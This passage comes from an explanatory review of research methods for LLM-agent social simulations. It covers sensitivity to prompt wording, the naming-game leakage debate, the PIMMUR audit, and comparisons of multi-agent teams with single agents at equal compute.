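GPT-5.2 cooperated at different rates in two supposedly equivalent baselines. Cooperation can't exceed 100%, so if moral language added 19.3 points, GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard description. In the persona test, it cooperated 98.2% of the time with the same prose persona and the same names for the two actions. An extra instruction to maximise total points, which appears in the published prompts as part of the second test's standard description, may explain the difference. This gap of at least 17 points may be the study's most realistic example of the problem, because nobody set out to create it.

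The other test varied whether the history of play was shown as a table or as sentences, and whether it included summary statistics. The largest effect on GPT-5.2 was 6.2 points, which was statistically significant. Gemini's cooperation changed by as much as 13.8 points, but this was not significant because its results varied more between runs. Judging by significance alone would therefore have identified GPT-5.2 as the sensitive model, even though its cooperation changed less.

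### The echo chamber

Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 social media users discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each agent had a fixed opinion and could post, reply, repost or stay silent in each of 15 rounds. The researchers measured what share of replies and reposts were between agents on the same side. They also calculated assortativity, which is 0 if agents interact without regard to opinion and 1 if they interact only with their own side.

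| Change to the simulation (GPT-5.2, May) | Assortativity | Same-side interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Links between like-minded agents: few, more, most | 0.142, 0.247, 0.287 | 46.2%, 54.2%, 53.8% |
| Best-connected agents: against regulation, for regulation | No significant difference | 69.0%, 75.9% |
| Posts each agent sees: 5, 10 | 0.247, 0.277 | 54.2%, 56.8% |
| Chance of being active: 0.3, 0.5 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
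| Rounds remembered: 2, 4 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The researchers set the threshold for an echo chamber at 50% same-side interaction, which the network with the fewest like-minded links doesn't reach. But with three groups (for, against and neutral), the assortativity formula implies that random mixing would have produced only about 37%. Agents favoured their own side in all three networks relative to that baseline, so whether a network counts as an echo chamber depends partly on the threshold.

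The October results for GPT-5.2 reversed two of these findings. The probability of being active now had a clear effect, raising assortativity by 0.068, while the number of visible posts had almost none (0.001, with a 95% interval of −0.018 to 0.021). The May estimate for visible posts, 0.030, lies outside that interval. Random variation could explain some of this, as could a change in the software or in the model served under the same name.

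The October study also rewrote the agents' profiles from bullets into prose, which lowered GPT-5.2's assortativity by 0.194. In May, going from the network with the fewest like-minded links to the one with the most had changed it by only 0.145. The choice of profile wording, which most papers would not mention, thus had a larger effect than the social structure under study. Prose also lowered the share of same-side interactions by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 but raised it by 7 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The bullets gave each agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, while the prose put it into words, so the models may have differed in how well they used the number.

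### Why more runs of one prompt don't help

A condition such as "strategic agents" allows many reasonable wordings, and a researcher who uses one of them has a sample of one. Let s<sub>w</sub> be the standard deviation of the average outcome across wordings, and s<sub>r</sub> the standard deviation across runs with the same wording. With W wordings and R runs of each, the variance of the condition's average is

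s<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup>/W + s<sub>r</sub><sup>2</sup>/(WR).

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) derives a longer version with terms for other sources of error, such as the choice of test questions. Adding runs of the same wording increases R, which appears only in the second term. The first term shrinks only with more wordings.

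As an invented example, suppose cooperation has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across wordings and 15 across runs. A researcher who can afford 30 runs could divide them in several ways:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 400 + 7.5 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 133.3 + 7.5 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 40 + 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 1 | 13.3 + 7.5 | 4.6 |

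The researcher with one wording would not notice the problem. The 30 runs have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 15/√30, or 2.7, when the true standard error is 20.2. With 300 runs, the calculated error would fall to 0.9, but the true error would stay at 20. Messing found the same pattern in simulations, where 95% intervals that ignored such choices contained the true value less often as the amount of data grew.

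Running thirty wordings once each gives the smallest error, but we can't then tell how much of the variation comes from wording and how much from chance. Repeating each wording lets us separate the two, which is a good reason to run ten wordings three times each instead.

Comparing two conditions can be easier than measuring one. Using the same wordings in both pairs the conditions, much as Fadel and colleagues paired their runs, so what matters is how much the effect itself varies across wordings. If that standard deviation is s<sub>d</sub>, the variance of the estimated effect is

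s<sub>d</sub><sup>2</sup>/W + 2s<sub>r</sub><sup>2</sup>/(WR).

With s<sub>d</sub> = 10 and s<sub>r</sub> = 15, thirty runs per condition give a standard error of 10.7 points if they all use one wording, and 5 points if they are split evenly across ten wordings. An effect can be stable across wordings even if the overall level of cooperation is not, but it can also be less stable than that level, since rewording a rule sometimes reverses its effect.

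The formulas treat wordings as random draws from a population of reasonable alternatives, but the three persona formats were not chosen that way. As a rough guide, GPT-5.2's three averages (98%, 23% and 97%) have a standard deviation of 43 points. The published interval suggests that chance variation between runs adds an error of only about 6 points to an average of 30 runs with the bullets. The overall average of 73% would also be misleading, because no format produced an average close to it. Researchers should report the result for each wording as well as the average.

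Wording doesn't always matter this much. Messing found that wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in scores on a safety benchmark, while the choice of judge model accounted for 44%. On a general knowledge test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. He recommends a small pilot study that varies several choices at once to see where the variance lies before spending the rest of the budget.

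### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Ye and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of change. One alters only how the simulation appears to the agents, such as the format of a persona, the order of equivalent instructions or the choice between synonyms. The other alters the design itself, such as the network, the length of agents' memory or the model.

If a result depends on formatting, something other than the social process under study is helping to produce it. The result may still be real for that prompt, but it is weak evidence about cooperation in general. If a result depends on the network, the researcher may have learned something about networks. Real echo chambers probably also depend on who is connected to whom, so the researcher should state which networks the claim covers. If a result depends on the model, the researcher should usually name the model instead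 of referring to "LLM agents".

Some changes are hard to classify as either presentation or design. Describing a game in moral terms leaves its payoffs unchanged, but people may also respond to moral language, so sensitivity to it could be part of what a researcher wants to simulate. The researchers therefore also ask whether each change has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory. They then judge a claim to be robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

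Classifying the changes leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. Ye and colleagues list "Left" and "Democrat" as alternative wordings of a persona, but many people on the left are not Democrats. They classify the number of visible posts as irrelevant to echo chambers, even though they cite earlier work in which exposure to content is a central cause. A researcher could protect a favoured claim by deciding afterwards that an inconvenient change was socially meaningful and only limits the claim's scope. To guard against this, researchers are meant to classify the changes and define what would count as preserving the claim before they see the results. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples were not preregistered audits. They changed their verdict on whether an echo chamber was present from "limited in scope" in May to "inconclusive" in October, reasoning that changes in the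 size of the measures did not show whether conditions had crossed a specified criterion for an echo chamber.

Independent judges could decide which wordings are equivalent. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated paraphrases of test questions and had language models remove any that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with this filtering on 97–98% of the pairs they checked. Personas are harder to judge than factual questions because emphasis is part of their meaning, but people who haven't seen the results could at least identify obvious mismatches.

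### How much checking a claim needs

Ye and colleagues hold that stronger claims need broader checks. A study that only suggests a hypothesis should still show that its result doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model. A study that claims a mechanism should also vary memory, the rules of interaction and the environment. Policy advice needs the most checking. More checks are also needed when agents have more freedom and when mistakes would have worse consequences.

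One objection is that simulations should only generate hypotheses, so effort is better spent testing those hypotheses with people than checking the simulations extensively. This is partly right, since a surprising pattern from a single prompt can be worth investigating, and a researcher who had to vary everything first might never find it. Ye and colleagues reply that people already use simulations to evaluate public health measures and platform policies. Even for exploration, it makes sense to try a few rewordings first because they cost far less than an experiment with human participants.

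Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, see the main value of simulations as explaining social patterns and suggesting hypotheses, and advise against making replication or prediction the primary goal. Their main concern is that language models behave like an "average persona", with less variety than real people. When people have to guess two thirds of the group's average guess, many choose 33, 50 or 66. GPT-4 also favoured those numbers but chose others much less often than people did. A simulation with this problem may still reproduce the broad pattern of group behaviour, but its exact proportions are less trustworthy, and its account of any individual agent is even less so. If the average behaviour also differs from that of people, researchers may learn little about people from the simulation.

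Of the 21 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 18 already made only qualitative claims about groups. Twenty included some sensitivity analysis, but nine varied only one kind of choice. Fourteen compared average behaviour with human data or earlier findings, and nine of those also examined how much behaviour varied.

Limiting claims to qualitative patterns does not remove the problem of wording, since even whether GPT-5.2 agents mostly cooperated or mostly defected depended on bullet points. This may help explain the contradictory results that Wu and colleagues describe for the same game. Fontana and colleagues found that some models kept cooperating even with opponents that defected up to 30% of the time, while Akata and colleagues found that models could defect permanently after one betrayal. The studies used different models and prompts, so both could be right about their own setups.

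A more practical objection is the number of runs required. The scheme lists 13 kinds of choice, and trying two options for each in every combination would take 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 configurations, or about 246,000 runs at 30 runs each. Changing one choice at a time takes only 14 configurations and 420 runs, but it misses effects that depend on combinations, such as a table that matters only against certain opponents. Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the choices most likely to affect the claimed mechanism and reporting which ones remain untested, since they don't expect anyone to test everything.

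Checking the effect of wording can take far fewer runs than this suggests. A researcher who already plans 30 runs per condition can give each run a different combination of wording, format and instruction order, and use the same combinations in both conditions. This adds no runs, although someone has to write the alternatives. If the effect is still clear, it holds on average across those choices. If it isn't, the researcher will need more runs to find out which choice matters. It is better to report results for each model separately, because an average over a few chosen models doesn't describe any wider population.

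A simulation could pass all these checks and still be unrealistic. Models trained on similar text could misrepresent human behaviour in the same way, and their agreement would then look like robustness.

### When sensitivity to wording is a finding

A large effect of bullet points is usually a defect in a simulation meant to represent people, but it may be the result worth reporting when the subject is the model itself. A company that uses GPT-5.2 agents to negotiate would want to know that an apparently harmless edit to the agents' instructions could make them switch from cooperating to defecting.

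Faghih and colleagues take this approach to ordinary test questions. For each question, they measure the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. Two models can have the same average score when one reliably answers a smaller set of questions and the other answers a larger set, but only under some wordings. The first model is better for someone who needs a correct answer every time, and the second is better for someone who can rephrase and try again.

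To show that the differences were not just due to chance, they asked four models the same questions in seven wordings and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers differed in correctness more often between wordings than within one wording. For one Qwen model on a test of common misconceptions, they differed 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% within one.

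The persona result passes a similar test, since a gap of 75 points is far larger than chance variation between runs could explain. It is therefore a finding about GPT-5.2, but a narrow one, because it comes from three texts and one game. Measuring how sensitive the model is to wording in practice would require a sample of the instructions that people actually write for such agents, with several equivalent versions of each. The outcome would be how much the model's behaviour varies across those versions, which an average would hide.

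## The naming game and agents that recognise the experiment

A prompt's wording can also affect behaviour by revealing which experiment the agent is in. Many textbooks describe the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a model trained on them may play the way they describe, regardless of the payoffs it is given. Researchers disagree about whether something similar happened in a simpler game, the naming game. Repeated runs partly resolve this disagreement.

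### How the game works

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and each proposes a name for the same thing. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. There is no reward for agreement across the whole group, but groups of people who play the game in a laboratory can still end up with one shared name. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language models would do the same.

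Each group normally has 24 agents running on the same model. The prompt describes a 100-round game with "Player 2" in which a match scores 100 points and a mismatch scores −50. It lists the permitted names in random order, shows what happened in the agent's last five rounds, and asks which name Player 1 should pick. It doesn't mention that the group has 24 members or that the partner keeps changing.

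The researchers ran 40 groups each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 27 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 of Llama 2, giving the agents ten letters to choose from. Groups of all four models agreed on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 rounds of play across the population. Llama 3 groups also converged with 200 agents, and when agents could choose from the whole alphabet.

### Which name wins

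If the letters were interchangeable, each would win equally often. The researchers checked this with two letters, Q and M, in 40 runs per model. They also sampled thousands of first moves, which agents make with an empty memory.

| Model | First moves that were M | Runs won by M | Runs won by Q | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 0 | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 0 | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
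| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 4 | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |

The p-values compare the wins with 40 tosses of a fair coin, treating each run as one observation. M clearly had an advantage in the three Llama models. For Claude, 40 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, so these runs don't establish a bias.

The advantage also depends on the names. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance.

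Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appears even when agents show no clear preference on their first move. Llama 3 agents picked Q slightly more often at first, but they still settled on M in every run.

Each agent is biased, but only once it has some history, because the bias comes from how it reacts to past interactions. When a Llama 3.1 agent has played M and then Q, and its partner gave the other letter both times, it next picks M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, so that it played Q and then M, it picks Q only 45.1% of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would pick the letter it played first equally often in both cases. Playing in a group gives an agent a history, but a researcher could also find the bias by showing invented histories to a single agent.

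With two names and a five-round memory, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded the model's probabilities for each state and ran the game from that table, which let them run most cases 1,000 times. Given a choice between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups on "his", although the four models had nearly identical first moves. Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. For one pair of words, the favourite won 63% of GPT-4o runs in the smallest groups shown and all of them in the largest.

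### Takeover by a committed minority

In another set of runs, every agent began with a memory full of successful rounds using one letter. The researchers then added agents that always gave the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that would switch the whole group to that letter.

| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
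| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

This part of the study supports a causal claim about the number of committed agents, because the groups being compared start in the same state and differ only in that number. Each experiment had ten runs, or three for Llama 3. The evidence for differences between models is weaker, because Llama 3 had larger groups and a three-round memory, either of which might explain why so few committed agents could overturn its conventions.

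The zero for Llama 3.1 means that its groups abandoned Q without any committed agents at all.

### The objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions arose spontaneously. They point to a rule in the study's code that deletes every other name from an agent's list after a match. Such a rule would make further matches on the matched name more likely, whatever the language model did.

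The main concern with the naming game is data leakage. The models' training text probably includes research on similar games, so the agents may be reproducing a published result rather than working out a convention themselves. The runs would look the same in either case.

Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked each one ten times whether the setup resembled any existing theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand. Most models identified a coordination game (one in which players gain by making the same choice) and advised repeating a successful move. They were worse at predicting that everyone would converge on one choice. The answer the paper prints in full describes a coordination game but doesn't mention the naming game.

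The 14 models include Llama 3 and a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. The question is also leading. A model that can name a theory when asked for one may not use it when prompted only for a letter.

### The authors' reply

Ashery and colleagues answered in August 2025 with *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They defend the trimming rule as a standard part of the naming game. It acts only on the agents in a pair and treats all names alike, so it can't explain why some names win more often or how a minority takes over. Sticking to a successful name can even delay wider agreement, because different pairs settle on different names.

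They begin their discussion of leakage by defining "emergent" to mean that local incentives lead to coordination across the group without central direction. Agents could know that repeating a successful move is sensible and still produce an emergent convention in this sense.

The authors also asked the models, five times each, whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. Most research on the naming game involves populations, so the authors take this as a sign that the models were not drawing on that research. But the prompt names a single opponent, so the answers may reflect only that wording. More importantly, if agents had locked in the first name that worked, as GPT-4.1 said rational players would, the group would have been stuck with several names.

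The rest of the reply is about behaviour that a memorised script would not produce:

- A committed minority can overturn a convention, although the standard advice would be to keep to it.
- Llama 3.1 groups gave up a convention that was working perfectly.
- The favoured name differs between models, and the same model doesn't always converge on the same name.
- In other games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, models often don't play like someone who knows the game.

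The authors add that a model may recognise a game without using that knowledge, and simply follow the prompt. They accept that leakage is a serious problem elsewhere and say they chose a coordination game partly to limit it. In informal tests with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, most models' responses attributed their choices to published research.

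### Whether the code forces agreement

The trimming rule probably doesn't apply to the language model agents. Barrie and Törnberg cite NG_module.py. The notes in Barrie's copy of the code, cjbarrie's *AI-norms*, list that file among the scripts that generate data for the theoretical model. This model is a simple simulation without language models that the study uses for comparison. According to the paper, its language model agents see the permitted names every time, along with both their failures and their successes.

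The results support the same conclusion. Agents whose lists contained only Q could never have said M, but Llama 3.1 groups that began with only Q in memory moved to M. Flint and colleagues also found convergence in nearly all cases with a memory that drops the oldest round. The reply is confusing because it defends the rule without saying which agents it applies to.

### Whether knowing the game explains the results

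Models advise repeating a successful name, and Llama 3.1 agents did so 99.4% of the time after a single success. After a single failure, they switched names 97.3% of the time. If agents always behaved this way and had only two names, Q and M, the group would never agree. When an agent using Q met one using M, each would switch to the other's name, and when the names matched, neither would switch. The number of agents using each name would therefore never change. Agreement must depend on how agents respond to longer histories, which Barrie and Törnberg's questions don't cover.

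Under the same rule, the takeovers are weaker evidence than the reply suggests. A single agent that always said M would eventually convert a whole group from Q, because it would convert every Q agent it met and never change itself. Agents could therefore lose their convention to a minority while following simple textbook advice. The rule does not explain why it took 10 committed agents out of 24 to replace M in Llama 3.1 groups, or why those groups gave up Q when nobody had challenged it.

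The distribution of winners is more informative. Knowing that groups converge doesn't help an agent choose between Q and M. If this knowledge were the whole explanation, each letter would win about half the runs, and a result of 40 to 0 would be almost impossible. This would not have been visible with one run per model, because M would win a single run half the time by chance.

Large groups of Llama 3.1 agents in the follow-up study agreed on a word from nine of the eleven pairs, but not from "old" and "young" or "less" and "more". If the agents had been acting on a belief that groups converge, they should have agreed on all eleven. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the game 432 times on eight networks of 16 agents, and found that longer memory could help or hinder coordination depending on the structure of the network.

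Training data can still influence the winner in other ways. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning started out neutral between two random strings but favoured one of them 63% of the time by the second round, so at least some of this bias comes from pretraining. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly began with A, and their groups settled on it. An agent that recognises a coordination game has good reason to choose A, since it is the most obvious letter for two players who can't confer. The results for Q and M count against a memorised outcome, but recognising the game may still help groups to agree.

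### How to test for recognition

Testing whether recognition drives play requires changing something and seeing whether the play changes. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives three possible explanations for a model conforming in Solomon Asch's experiment, in which participants hear others give a wrong answer before giving their own. The model may be susceptible to social pressure, it may have recognised the experiment and acted the part of a participant, or it may be reproducing response rates from its training data.

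Researchers can alter the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour is no longer rewarded, as *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does with well-known experiments. In the naming game, they could reward mismatches and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Agents would then stop agreeing if they follow the payoffs, but would still converge if they follow a remembered result.

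Another option is to tell half the groups that they are playing the naming game and what usually happens in it. If these groups played differently from the others, that would show that such knowledge can affect play. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the other groups might have recognised the game anyway.

Researchers could also disguise the game while keeping its payoffs and history, for example by presenting it as two warehouses choosing a label for the same product. They would use only disguises in which models fail to recognise the game. They would need several, since rewording a prompt can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognition. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that any disguise would hide the game's structure well enough, and would prefer an entirely new game or strict control over the training data.

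### The PIMMUR audit

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, looked for this and other problems across the field. PIMMUR stands for six requirements for simulations of human society:

- **Profile:** agents have distinct backgrounds or personalities.
- **Interaction:** agents influence one another, instead of reacting to summaries that the researcher wrote.
- **Memory:** agents carry information from one step to the next.
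- **Minimal control:** the prompt doesn't tell agents to produce the expected result.
- **Unawareness:** agents can't tell what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data on real people.

The January 2026 version covers 42 studies, 34 of which released enough detail to assess. Three of those met all six requirements. The paper reports that 90.7% of studies violated at least one, but 31 out of 34 is 91.2%, and no whole number of studies out of 34 gives 90.7%. The discrepancy makes little difference, and even if the other eight studies met every requirement, 74% of the 42 would have violated at least one.

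A study can still fail on a minor point. In an earlier version of the audit, the simulated Voat forum met every requirement except memory.

To measure awareness, the researchers showed each study's prompts to five models and asked them to name the social phenomenon under study. The models were right in 81 of 170 answers (47.6%). As in Barrie and Törnberg's test, the question was leading because it asked whether the prompts replicated a social experiment. The figure is therefore better evidence of how often models can identify an experiment when asked than of how often they do so while taking part.

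The five models also judged that the prompts steered agents towards the expected result in 65.3% of cases. Zhou and colleagues consider this too strict, because the models flagged even harmless details such as assigned personality traits. In the earlier version, the researchers themselves judged that 13 of 32 studies had this problem.

### What happened in the re-runs

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five of the experiments with changes meant to meet the requirements.

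| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Social balance | Agents had to work out how the other two got on | Balanced relationships fell from 60.7% to 10.9% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages became more distorted, reversing the original conclusion |
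| Herd effect | Replaced a count of others' answers with a conversation | Agents switched to the majority's answer less often |
| Network growth | Hid how many friends each agent had | The distribution of friendships came closer to Twitter's |

The fake news experiment gives the clearest evidence that a prompt helped to produce a result. The original prompt told agents that people often show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, and instructed the agents to do the same. In the re-run, 30 GPT-3.5 agents discussed a false news item for 20 rounds. The versions with and without the instruction were otherwise identical, so the version without it serves as a matched control.

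The number of independent observations is less clear. The two percentages equal 101 and 59 out of 180 agents, which would fit one run per condition for each of the six news items. If so, the independent observations were six pairs of runs, not 180 agents per condition. If belief fell for all six items, a sign test would give p = 0.03. Results did vary between items, since nearly every group rejected false claims about natural science within five rounds.

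Belief in fake news is also an indirect measure of confirmation bias. An agent with a strong bias should reject false news that contradicts what it already believes, so an agent that believes less fake news isn't necessarily less biased.

The social balance experiment has a more serious problem. Balance theory predicts that relationships among three people will settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompts told agents how the other two felt about each other, and all five models recognised the theory. In the re-run, agents with different personalities talked for five rounds and had to infer those feelings. A sentiment analysis program then classified each agent's description of the others as positive or negative.

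Zhou and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how readily models form balanced relationships. But they removed the information that agents needed when they removed the clue that could reveal the experiment. An agent can't befriend its enemy's enemy if it doesn't know who that is. Errors by the sentiment program could also make balanced relationships look unbalanced.

The size of the drop suggests that the agents had little basis for liking or disliking one another. Three agents can like or dislike one another in 64 ways. If the two members of each pair have to feel the same way, five of these are balanced by the paper's definition. Random relationships would therefore be balanced 7.8% of the time, not much less than the 10.9% in the re-run.

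A better test would have four versions. Agents would either learn the relationships directly or have to infer them, each in a recognisable and a disguised setting. Personalities and scoring would stay the same. Comparing the recognisable and disguised versions would show the effect of recognition. The herd experiment needs the same design, because a conversation may convey the majority's view less clearly than a count does.

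### Learning about people and learning about models

Recognition is most damaging when researchers want to learn about people. If agents converge because their training data includes reports that people do, their convergence is not new evidence about people. Barrie and Törnberg point out that human participants can pose a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. But most participants have read far less of the literature than a language model's training data contains.

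Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat language models as stand-ins for people, but they also say in their reply that the takeovers match predictions from human experiments and theory. In the paper, they give a threshold of 25% of the group from experiments with people and a range of 10% to 40% from theory. Only three of the eight thresholds for language models fall within that range, so the match is loose even before considering leakage.

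Recognition matters less if the question is what causes the models' behaviour. Groups with and without a committed minority receive the same description of the game, so recognising the game can't by itself explain why only some groups change their convention. Recognition becomes a confounder when the treatment also makes the experiment easier or harder to recognise, as in the social balance re-run. The audit's other requirements may not apply to this question either. The naming game's identical agents would fail the profile requirement, but a researcher studying how copies of one model coordinate needs identical agents.

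Recognition of the experiment still limits how far the results generalise to other settings. Agents that coordinate well in a textbook game may do worse at agreeing on file names in a shared software project, where nothing in the prompt resembles an experiment.

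## Teams compared with one agent given equal computation

Developers often give a task to several agents because they expect a team to do better than one agent. Researchers test this by comparing the team's accuracy with a single agent's. In most of these comparisons, the team also uses much more computation, which confounds the result.

### What comes with extra agents

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of debate. Every agent answers a question independently, then reads all the answers from the previous round and revises its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer wins. With five agents and three rounds, the model runs 15 times instead of once. The team gets five separate attempts, two chances to revise each one, and far more text to reason in. Its context is also divided, since each agent sees only its own prompt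 and the messages it receives. That can hurt if one agent fails to pass on a fact another needs, or help if one long prompt would have confused a single agent.

Pooling separate attempts can raise accuracy even if the agents never communicate. If five independent agents each have a 60% chance of being right, at least three of them will be right 68% of the time.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averaged those results over 14 combinations of model and test, and found accuracies of 67.0% for a single agent, 71.5% for debate and 74.7% for the vote. Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single agent, but the agents would have done about 3 points better still by voting without debating. Extra computation can't explain the vote's lead over debate, because the vote used only answers that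 the agents had already produced for the debate.

Theoretical work has not settled whether debate should help. Choi and colleagues model agents that treat one another's answers as evidence, and find that the agents' average accuracy is expected to stay the same from round to round. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a model by Hu and colleagues in which debate can improve on the first vote under certain conditions.

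Counting calls understates how much a debate costs, because agents also have to read each other's messages. For K agents and T rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of single answers that would use the same number of tokens:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With five agents and three rounds, this is 15 + 40r. In one experiment, such a debate used as many tokens as 22 single answers, so a vote of five would have been far cheaper than the debate. A cheaper baseline that does at least as well still counts against the team. To credit the team with a gain, the baseline needs at least as much computation.

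### Equal budgets of thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave teams and single agents the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used questions from FRAMES and four-step questions from MuSiQue, two tests that require the model to link several facts.

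A single agent could use the whole computation budget in one call, while a team had to share it. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, and each agent handled one step with an equal part of the budget. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, agents answered separately and a judge picked the best answer. Two other designs, one with parallel subtasks and one with specialised roles, gave broadly similar results.

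| Thinking budget (tokens) | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

These are averages over the four models and two tests. The single agent had the highest average at budgets of 500 tokens or more, but at the largest budget it led debate and the ensemble by less than a point.

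Each question is a separate run here, so the questions can count as independent observations. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, while the team answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. If neither were better, a split that uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. For Qwen, the split was 96 to 60 (p ≈ 0.005). The single agent also stayed ahead when another model reworded the questions.

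The budget is a ceiling, and agents often stop well short of it, so a team and a single agent with the same budget can use very different amounts of computation. With a ceiling of 10,000 tokens, Qwen scored 26.3% on FRAMES both alone and as an ensemble, but the ensemble used 5,571 thinking tokens per question and the single agent used 1,307. Teams also used more computation in some of their wins. With a ceiling of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% on MuSiQue in a debate and 41.9% alone, but the debate reportedly used three times as many thinking tokens.

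The debate was also limited because agents were prompted to reason in private and output only a final answer, so they never read each other's arguments. The results are weak evidence about debates in which agents share their reasoning.

### Faults in budget control

Researchers can enforce a strict token limit on models that they run themselves. For Gemini, Tran and Kiela had to use a setting in Google's commercial interface, where the budget is only a guide. With a requested budget of 100 tokens, reported usage was between 219 and 406 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro teams and 84 for the single agent. Google sets a minimum budget for some models, which might explain the teams' excess, since a team splits its 100 tokens over several calls. With 100 tokens requested, the sequential team scored 65.4% on FRAMES and the single agent scored 36.8%. With 1,000, the team scored 67.0% and the single agent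 68.0%.

The reported token counts are hard to check. With a ceiling of 10,000 thinking tokens, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1,687, but the visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens. Either the model did most of its reasoning in tokens that weren't shown, or the reported count was too high.

These faults account for much of the teams' lead at the smallest budget. Debate beat the single agent by 8 points across all four models, but by only 2 for Qwen and DeepSeek, whose budgets were properly enforced. Even that lead may come from extra text, because the messages agents send one another don't count toward the thinking budget.

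### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see (including its own reasoning so far), and M the messages a team produces from C.

1. The agents can select, summarise or garble what is in C, but they have no other source of information about Y.
2. By the data processing inequality, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing C into messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any.
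3. Suppose there is a good rule for guessing Y from M. An agent with C could generate the same messages itself and apply the same rule, and it would be right just as often.
4. The lowest error rate achievable with C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable with M.

The argument assumes that the team has no evidence or tools that the single agent lacks, and that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook facts in long prompts and run out of space to reason. A message listing the prime factors of a 300-digit number adds no information in this sense, because the number determines them, but it would save the reader an enormous amount of work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi similarly notes that communication is one way to use computation, and that the inequality doesn't show whether it is better or worse than taking more samples.

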